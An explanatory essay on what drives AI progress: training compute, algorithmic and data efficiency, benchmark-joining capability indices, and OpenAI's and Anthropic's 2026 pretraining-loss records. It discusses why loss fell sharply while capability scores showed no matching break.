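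Data can have a large effect. Epoch AI gives the example of DistilBERT, a small model that learned from the outputs of a larger one. It kept 97% of the larger model's capabilities and used 3% of the training compute. But that comparison leaves out the compute used to train the larger model, so some of the apparent gain comes from hardware.

An experiment published in September 2026 tested data and model design separately. For each year from 2019 to 2025, the researchers chose one public dataset and one published model recipe (a design with its training settings). They trained new models on all 49 combinations. The oldest dataset had about 9 billion tokens, from web pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. The newest contains text that a program picked from a far larger collection of web pages as most likely to improve a model. The recipes ranged from GPT-2's to that of OLMo 2, an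 open model.

The researchers compared the models on ten fairly easy tests, most of them multiple-choice, rather than on loss, because some datasets are easier to predict than others. At 10^19 FLOP, six years of improvements in data were worth a 12.0-fold increase in computing power, and six years of improvements in model recipes were worth a 3.7-fold increase.

The researchers concluded that the two kinds of improvement are mostly independent, since adding a separate effect for each explained 88% of the variation in test scores. But the gains in compute efficiency overlap considerably. Multiplying the 12.0-fold gain from better data by the 3.7-fold gain from the other improvement gives 44-fold, whereas improving both together raised efficiency 1.57-fold a year, or only about 15-fold over six years. On a logarithmic scale, data accounts for more than half of that 15-fold gain in either order,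 at 92% if counted first and 52% if counted second.

These results may not hold for large models. The biggest runs used about a hundred-millionth of GPT-6 Astra's training compute. Careful selection of training text helps a small model a lot because it can store little information, but strict selection may leave a large model with too little text. Forethought cites a study which found that filtering data helps at small scale, but that with enough compute it is best not to filter at all.

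Model design, by contrast, probably matters more at large scale. Many inventions keep a huge training run from becoming unstable or running out of memory. Experiments with small models don't measure this benefit, because small models rarely have those problems. The contributions of algorithms and hardware are also hard to separate because some algorithms are valuable mainly for letting developers use more hardware.

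The results also depend on the choice of tests. Models trained on a 2020 dataset that includes legal opinions, patents and computer code did worse than those trained on the 2019 one, probably because the tests consist mostly of questions in ordinary English. A programming test might have ranked the datasets differently. The experiment also left out text written by other models and material from paid experts, both of which AI companies now rely on.

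A small project called nanochat has a model that costs about $73 to train and matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests. Training GPT-2 cost about $43,000 in 2019, almost 600 times as much. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* suggests that cheaper hardware might have cut the cost 6-fold, better learning algorithms 5-fold, better use of the chips 2.5-fold and better data 8-fold. These factors are guesses chosen to fit the total, but they are consistent with no single cause having dominated.

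### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Most benchmarks become too easy within a year or two, so they can't track progress for long. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, developed a way to join many benchmarks into one scale. They give each model a capability and each benchmark a difficulty, and assume that:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−slope × (capability − difficulty)))

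A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. The benchmark's slope controls how quickly scores rise with capability around that point. On this scale, GPT-4 has a capability of 1.60, GPT-4.5 has 2.09 and GPT-5 has 2.65. On an imaginary benchmark with a difficulty of 2.09 and a slope of 4, the three models would score about 12%, 50% and 90%.

A computer program finds the values that best fit all the known scores, which in this study came from 179 models on 38 benchmarks and numbered 1,324. Two models can be compared even if they were tested on different benchmarks, as long as enough other models were tested on overlapping sets of benchmarks to link them. Epoch AI uses this method for its Epoch Capabilities Index, which has different units and is updated regularly.

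The leading models gained about 0.55 units a year. To estimate how much of this came from compute, Ho, Denain and colleagues used three generations of Meta's Llama models, because the models within each generation differ mainly in compute. After they subtracted compute's effect, about 0.30 units a year remained, which is equivalent to needing about 6 times less training compute each year.

By this central estimate, better algorithms and data accounted for slightly more than half of the progress, compared with 5% to 40% in the 2024 study. One likely reason for the difference is that the newer figures include reasoning models, whereas the 2024 study measured only pretraining.

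The new estimate is also very uncertain. The first two Llama generations imply annual gains of 4-fold and 5-fold, but the third implies 20-fold, and nobody has explained the difference. The full range is 1-fold to 50-fold a year. The calculation also assumes that a new method gives the same benefit at every scale, which the experiments with LSTMs contradict. Nor does a single number show how models differ across skills. When the study appeared, Claude models did better at coding than their overall capability predicted and worse on a test that involved images, while Google's Gemini models had the opposite pattern.

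Some estimates are higher still. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from MIRI, an AI safety research institute, looks at the models that reached each level of capability with the least training compute. It estimates that the compute required fell 16-fold to 60-fold a year between 2023 and 2025. These figures are for matching an existing model, which may be much easier than building a better one.

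In February 2026, Ho's best guess was that efficiency across all of training improved 10-fold a year, with an 80% chance that the true figure lies between 2-fold and 50-fold. Ho was suspicious of this estimate because it implies that the methods behind DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model released nearly six years after GPT-2, are about a million times more efficient than GPT-2's, although the two designs don't look that different. Better data and scale-dependent gains could explain much of this improvement, but Ho wasn't sure that they could explain all of it.

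### Do leading companies have a "secret sauce"?

If compute explains most progress, any company with enough chips should be able to build a leading model. If private methods explain it, chips won't be enough. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, tested this at MIT with 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025. They used scores on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the MMLU exam, and divided each score among four influences:

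- the model's training compute
- its release date, which captures progress that all developers share
- its developer, which captures the "secret sauce" of private data and methods
- everything else about the individual model

They measured scores in log-odds, the natural logarithm of the ratio of right answers to wrong ones. Using ten times as much compute adds 0.79 to the log-odds, enough to raise a score from 50% to 69%. Shared progress over the whole period had the same effect as using 7.5 times as much compute.

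To study the frontier, the researchers compared the best model from the start of the period, Llama 2 70B, with the best from the end, GPT-4.5. After a correction for guessing, the score rose from 30.2% to 84.6%, an increase of 2.5 in log-odds. They attribute 2.9 to compute, 0.7 to shared progress and 0.3 to the developer, partly offset by a reduction of 1.3 from factors specific to the models. They conclude that compute explains 80% to 90% of performance at the frontier.

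That share is probably too high, because it depends on an unofficial estimate that GPT-4.5 used about 4 × 10^27 FLOP, which is 20 times the figure in the previous section and four times GPT-6 Astra's total. If GPT-4.5 used 2 × 10^26 FLOP, as given in the previous section, compute grew only about 250-fold between the two models instead of 5,000-fold. Its contribution then falls from 2.9 to about 1.9, which is still by far the largest. Mertens and colleagues also repeated their analysis without the models whose compute figures depend on such estimates, and compute remained the main cause.

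Compute predicts differences between ordinary models much less well. Across all 809 models, it explains 32% of the variation in scores, while the developer explains 14% and features of the individual model 47%. Even after allowing for release date, one model could be 41 times as efficient as another from the same developer. Better methods also made small models much more efficient. Among the major developers, the compute needed to score 15% above guessing fell 50-fold in about two years.

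Developers seem to differ in efficiency. The study estimates that Microsoft's models are about 61 times as efficient as those from small developers, and DeepSeek's 2.3 times as efficient. Part of Microsoft's lead may come from its small Phi models, which were trained largely on text written by other models, so their totals leave out some of the compute used to create them.

It is unclear whether the companies at the frontier have an advantage over small developers. OpenAI's estimated advantage is about 10-fold, but the data include so few of its models that it may have no advantage at all. The same is true of Anthropic and xAI. The researchers initially left out reasoning models. When they added ten, progress at the frontier depended less on scale, though scale was still the largest factor.

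The studies differ in what they measured and in the size of the models they used:

| Study | What it measured | Years | Scale | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues | Pretraining loss of 231 published models | 2012–2023 | Small research models to frontier models | Compute needed halves every 8 months; scale explains 60% to 95% of gains |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Loss of new models built with older and newer methods | Methods of 2012–2023 | Up to about 10^18 FLOP, extrapolated to about 10^23 | Under 10-fold from tested changes at small scale; 3,360-fold or 6,930-fold in total when extrapolated |
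| Datasets and recipes in combination | Scores of new models on ten easy tests | 2019–2025 | 10^17 to 10^19 FLOP | 12.0-fold from data, 3.7-fold from model recipes |
| Ho, Denain and colleagues | Scores of 179 published models on 38 benchmarks | Models up to 2025 | Published models, including the frontier | About 6-fold less compute needed each year (range 1 to 50) |
| Mertens and colleagues | MMLU-Pro scores of 809 published models | 2022–2025 | Small models to GPT-4.5 | Compute explains 80% to 90% of frontier performance, but 32% of differences among all models |

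## OpenAI's and Anthropic's training-loss records

Until late 2026, the leading AI companies kept their pretraining losses secret, so outsiders had to study small experiments or published models. OpenAI released its record on 22 November 2026, and Anthropic followed on 4 December. OpenAI's loss fell about seven times faster after February 2026 than before, and extra training compute probably explains only a small part of that. But loss is an incomplete measure of capability. OpenAI's o3 has almost the same loss as GPT-4o but is far more capable, because OpenAI trained it with reinforcement learning and let it reason at length.

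### What OpenAI measured

OpenAI tested 13 models, starting with GPT-3.5, on a fixed sample of its own code that it had kept out of their training. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains that the calculation uses natural logarithms. The losses are therefore easy to turn into probabilities, since e^(−loss) is the probability a model typically gives to the correct next token (strictly, the geometric mean). The table does this for the losses in overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) and for two that oaoage reports:

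| Model | Pretraining loss | Typical probability of the correct token |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 37.2% |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 40.3% |
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 40.5% |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 41.6% |
| The model that began producing groundbreaking mathematics | 0.76 | 46.8% |

Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, published the record to support his argument that AI's intelligence comes from training a network to predict, or equivalently compress, a huge amount of text. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), he argues that most of the techniques that appear to give AI separate abilities only harness this intelligence.

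Prediction and compression are equivalent because a program can give short codes to the continuations it expects and long codes to surprising ones. A million tokens of OpenAI's code would shrink to about 164 kilobytes using GPT-4's predictions and 137 kilobytes using the 0.76 model's. Pachocki thinks the better compressor has learned more about how the code works.

Raschka finds it fascinating how well loss still matches models' real-world performance. OpenAI expects further "transformative capabilities" at a loss of 0.68 to 0.70, according to overfeed.news. However, Zvi Mowshowitz's post *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), on the blog Don't Worry About the Vase, quotes Yudkowsky's remark that nobody predicted which capabilities would appear at which loss. If Yudkowsky is right, forecasts of which capabilities will appear at a loss of 0.70 are mostly guesswork.

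### The break in February 2026

*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for METR by Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), fits two connected straight lines to OpenAI's data and estimates from the data where they meet. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. Nine months at the new rate lower the loss by 0.117, a drop that would have taken more than five years at the old rate. The fit excludes an unreleased OpenAI model.

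Scaling laws predict that if compute grows by the same factor every year and nothing else changes, loss will fall by less each year.

The factor of seven is less certain than the break itself. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports METR's range as four to ten, depending on how one fits the trend. The earlier rate also averages two very different periods. Loss fell by 0.08 from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4, then hardly changed for almost three years, up to GPT-5.2. The new rate looks especially fast compared with that plateau.

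Toby Ord worries that the shape of the curve is an artefact, and OpenAI admits that the sample of code is small. OpenAI also changed its tokenizer, the program that divides text into tokens, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. Longer tokens are harder to predict, so the change would hide some of the progress between those two models if OpenAI didn't correct for it. That could make the plateau look flatter than it was, but it wouldn't produce a steep fall in 2026 unless the tokenizer changed again.

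Ord's other objection is that newer models train on more code, so their loss on code may fall faster than their loss on other text. Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* measured open-weight models' losses on code, web pages and miscellaneous text, and found that they correlated strongly. This weakens the objection, although OpenAI's private mix of training text could still differ from that of open models.

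### How much of the fall is due to compute

Hardware growth did not speed up anywhere near sevenfold in 2026. The largest AI data centre went from about 690,000 H100 equivalents in March to a projected 1.1 million in July. OpenAI's total capacity had already grown more than 16-fold during 2024 and 2025, when its loss was nearly flat. A company can add a lot of hardware without improving its pretraining, because it can use the hardware for other things.

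The compute used in each training run is more relevant, and comparing GPT-4.5 with GPT-4 gives a rough estimate of how much extra compute lowers loss. GPT-4.5 probably used about ten times GPT-4's compute, and its loss was 0.034 lower. At that rate, getting from GPT-4.5's loss of 0.876 to 0.76 would take about 2,600 times more compute, even without diminishing returns. No company had enough hardware for that. GPT-6 Astra used about five times GPT-4.5's compute, which would account for only a fifth of that drop in loss.

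This calculation is crude because the compute figures are outside estimates and OpenAI hasn't said how much compute the 0.76 model used. But even if it used 50 times as much as GPT-4.5, that would explain only half of the fall. Hardware may also have helped in a way that FLOP counts don't measure. Newer servers have more fast memory, which makes it cheaper to run models with many more parameters, so companies have more reason to train them.

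If compute grew fivefold, better algorithms and data would have to account for the remaining factor of roughly 500. If all of those improvements came in the 21 months after GPT-4.5, efficiency would have grown about 35-fold per year. That is much faster than most estimates in the previous section, so it would suggest that research had sped up.

### Two years of improvements at once

The alternative is that OpenAI had many of the improvements earlier but didn't get them into a released model. Spread over the three and two-thirds years since GPT-4, a 500-fold gain is only about 5.5-fold a year, which is ordinary. (Rounding in the published losses could make it anything from about 4 to 9.)

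gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, makes this case from public information. OpenAI's co-founder Greg Brockman described Spud, a model from around March 2026, as two years of research coming to fruition at the same time. gw also says it is widely known that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for the two years before that. Once it fixed the problem, it could apply the accumulated research and then use hardware it already had for several larger runs. Outsiders usually estimate that the biggest runs take three to four months, so there was time for this between Spud and GPT-6.2.

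gw doesn't claim that this is definitely right, only that other explanations have to beat it. That seems fair. It accounts for both the plateau and the break without requiring researchers to become suddenly more productive. The evidence is thin, though, since it includes a company leader's description of his own product. GPT-5.5 also had roughly the same loss as GPT-4.5, so most of the fall came after it. The later, larger runs may therefore have mattered more than the first release of delayed ideas, or OpenAI may have kept finding new ones.

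### AI help with research

AI systems now write code and run experiments for the people who build them, which could speed up the search for better methods. The best evidence comes from METR's investigation of Anthropic in autumn 2026, conducted with access to the company's internal data. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports METR's finding that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as before October 2025, with an interval of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI was probably responsible for most of the acceleration.

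Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works out what a doubling implies. Capabilities depend on both training compute and efficiency. If compute keeps growing at its old rate, efficiency has to grow perhaps two to three times faster for overall progress to double. Finding more efficient methods takes both researchers' work and compute for experiments. Cotra assumes that these matter equally, so that progress on methods rises with the square root of the work done:

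speed-up in researchers' work = (speed-up in efficiency gains)^2

Researchers would therefore need to work four to nine times faster. Cotra raises this to about ten, because faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner. Anthropic's staff informally estimate the speed-up at about 12 times. The agreement is not very strong evidence, because people judge their own productivity poorly and a different assumption about experiments would change the exponent.

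Outsiders can't check METR's conclusion properly because Anthropic had METR's most informative evidence removed from the public report. Some of the public evidence also has another explanation. *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), a running thread of posts, points out that OpenAI's models began improving about twice as fast in 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models. Anthropic's rate didn't double until late 2025. Perhaps Anthropic began large-scale reasoning training later than OpenAI, and that kind of training caused both doublings.

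The timing makes AI help a weaker explanation for OpenAI's loss. A model released in early 2026 depended largely on research from 2025 or earlier, when AI gave researchers less help. AI may have contributed more to the later models, so a backlog and AI help could both be part of the explanation.

### Data that would separate the explanations

Cotra, Denain and Cunningham recognise that more data would help. Raschka would like to see the same losses plotted against training compute instead of dates. That would be a good start, because a model with lower loss than an older one at the same compute must have better methods or data. OpenAI could then show when it discovered each method. Old discoveries would support the backlog explanation, and a burst of new ones would suggest that research had sped up. Records of who or what made the discoveries would help measure AI's contribution.

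The next year of losses will be informative even without such records. OpenAI's loss would fall from 0.76 to 0.70 in less than five months at the 2026 rate, but would take nearly three years at the earlier rate. If the cause was a backlog, progress should slow once OpenAI has used it up. Pachocki instead thinks there could be an avalanche of fundamental advances in pretraining as soon as 2027.

### Anthropic's curve

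Kaplan published Anthropic's losses in response to Pachocki. Each company measured loss on its own code, so outsiders can compare how fast the two curves fall but not their levels. According to Techkoll, METR found that Anthropic's loss also fell faster in 2026, but the change was less distinct than in OpenAI's. This may be partly because Anthropic's loss had kept falling before 2026, while OpenAI's was almost flat.

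This fits the backlog explanation fairly well, because a company that kept improving its pretraining would have less to catch up on. If AI help were the main cause at both companies, one might expect at least as clear a break at Anthropic, where METR found a large effect. But the two curves are based on different code, and the companies may use AI differently, so the comparison is inconclusive.

Pachocki had also suggested using loss to slow AI development down. Each company would agree not to go below a certain loss until it understood and could monitor its models well enough. Kaplan calls loss an excellent research tool but sees three drawbacks in using it as a limit:

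- Loss doesn't register what a model gains from reinforcement learning.
- Developers can move the number by changing how they train a model or format the test.
- A limit on loss would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which could be more dangerous.

Ivanov's extreme example of the second problem is a model that can never produce the letter Z. It would have an infinite loss on any text containing a Z, yet it could be arbitrarily capable.

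### GPT-4o and o3

GPT-4o and o3 have almost the same loss, 0.904 and 0.902, but their capability scores are 127 and 149. These figures, given earlier, come from oaoage, which cites Kaplan's article as its source.

oaoage labels these scores AECI, which Cotra describes as Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 on it. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) uses the same value for that model and puts GPT-5 at 150, which gives an idea of the scale. The 22 points between GPT-4o and o3 are slightly more than the distance from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to GPT-5.

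OpenAI's first reasoning model, o1, came between GPT-4o and o3. It had the same loss as GPT-4o and scored 142.5, so most of the gain came with the first generation of reasoning training. GPT-4.5's loss was 0.028 lower than GPT-4o's, and it scored only 10 points higher. At that rate, OpenAI would have needed a loss of about 0.84 to match o3's score through pretraining, and its models didn't reach that loss until 2026.

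Anthropic's models show a smaller version of the same effect. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140.

### What reinforcement learning and reasoning add

Reinforcement learning changes how a model uses what it has learned. When developers use it for mathematics and programming, the model attempts each problem many times, and a program checks each answer or runs the code. Training then makes the model more likely to take the kinds of steps that led to correct answers. Over many problems, the model gets better at skills such as trying a different approach or checking its own result.

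Raschka describes pretraining as giving a model knowledge and later training as letting it access that knowledge. The surrounding software, which can run code or search files for the model, lets it apply that knowledge. A base model's training data may include every fact needed for a proof, and the model may still be unlikely to put them in the right order.

Reasoning also gives the model more computation for each answer. A model that must immediately give the product of two long numbers has to do all the computation while producing the first few digits. If it can write down intermediate results, it can use each one in the next step. Pretraining loss can't capture this benefit because it measures only how well a base model predicts existing text. According to overfeed.news, OpenAI confirms that writing out a chain of reasoning doesn't reduce a model's loss.

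This extra ability requires more hardware. Suppose a model uses 100 billion parameters for each token, at two FLOP per parameter. A 200-token answer then takes 4 × 10^13 FLOP. If the model first writes 20,000 tokens of reasoning, the total is about 100 times higher. Reinforcement learning requires many such attempts. Just generating the text for 100 attempts at each of 100,000 problems would take about 4 × 10^22 FLOP, about an eighth of the compute used to train GPT-3.

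o3's advantage over GPT-4o is therefore not evidence that hardware stopped mattering. Epoch AI found that progress on three of four capability measures became roughly two to three times faster with reasoning models. But developers increased reinforcement learning, the length of reasoning and the compute used for answers within a few months of one another, so the data can't separate their effects.

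Progress on the fourth measure didn't speed up. This measure is based on machine-learning problems for which a model must submit working code within five attempts and without outside tools. Progress did speed up on the other three, which mostly cover mathematics and programming, where programs can easily check answers and reinforcement learning therefore works well. Abilities that are harder to check may have improved less, although Epoch AI had only about a year of earlier data for the fourth measure.

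Better training can also reduce the compute that reasoning needs. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5* (2025) reports that GPT-5 outperformed o3 in the company's own tests while writing 50% to 80% fewer tokens. A model can improve by reasoning for longer or by making better use of each token, and only longer reasoning requires more hardware per answer.

Ivanov estimated how much open-weight models improve when pretraining loss stays the same. For 19 reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026, Ivanov predicted each model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index from its loss and release date. At a fixed loss, scores rose by 6.9 points a year. The best open-weight reasoning models improved by 13.3 points a year overall, so about half of that pace (52%, with an interval of 35% to 75%) didn't depend on lower loss.

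This is useful evidence that Pachocki's measure captures only part of recent progress. But it covers only nineteen models, and Ivanov thinks the figure may not hold for the leading private models. Hardware also contributed to the half that didn't depend on loss, since that half includes gains from longer reasoning and larger reinforcement-learning runs.

### Why capability scores show no similar break

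If pretraining improved so quickly in 2026, one would expect capability scores to speed up at the same time. Techkoll reports that neither the Epoch Capabilities Index nor METR's own index shows a break at that point. (METR's finding of a doubling at Anthropic concerned a single company from October 2025, and included models that it hadn't released.)

On 5 December, METR's Megan Kinniment, Manish Shetty and Brian Goodrich suggested an explanation in a research note that had less review than METR's usual reports. They think models differ both in how well they predict text and in how effectively they use additional output tokens. From GPT-4o to o3, capability rose sharply because the models made much better use of reasoning, while loss stayed the same. In 2026, the loss of OpenAI's models fell quickly. If gains from reasoning slowed at the same time, overall capability could have kept rising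 at a steady rate.

The explanation is plausible, and GPT-4o and o3 show that the two abilities can improve separately. It is still a hypothesis, because nobody has shown that gains from reasoning slowed in 2026. Both indices let models use as many output tokens as are useful, so their scores combine the two abilities. One test would be to give every model the same small number of tokens for each problem. If the explanation is right, capability scores should then also show a break in 2026.
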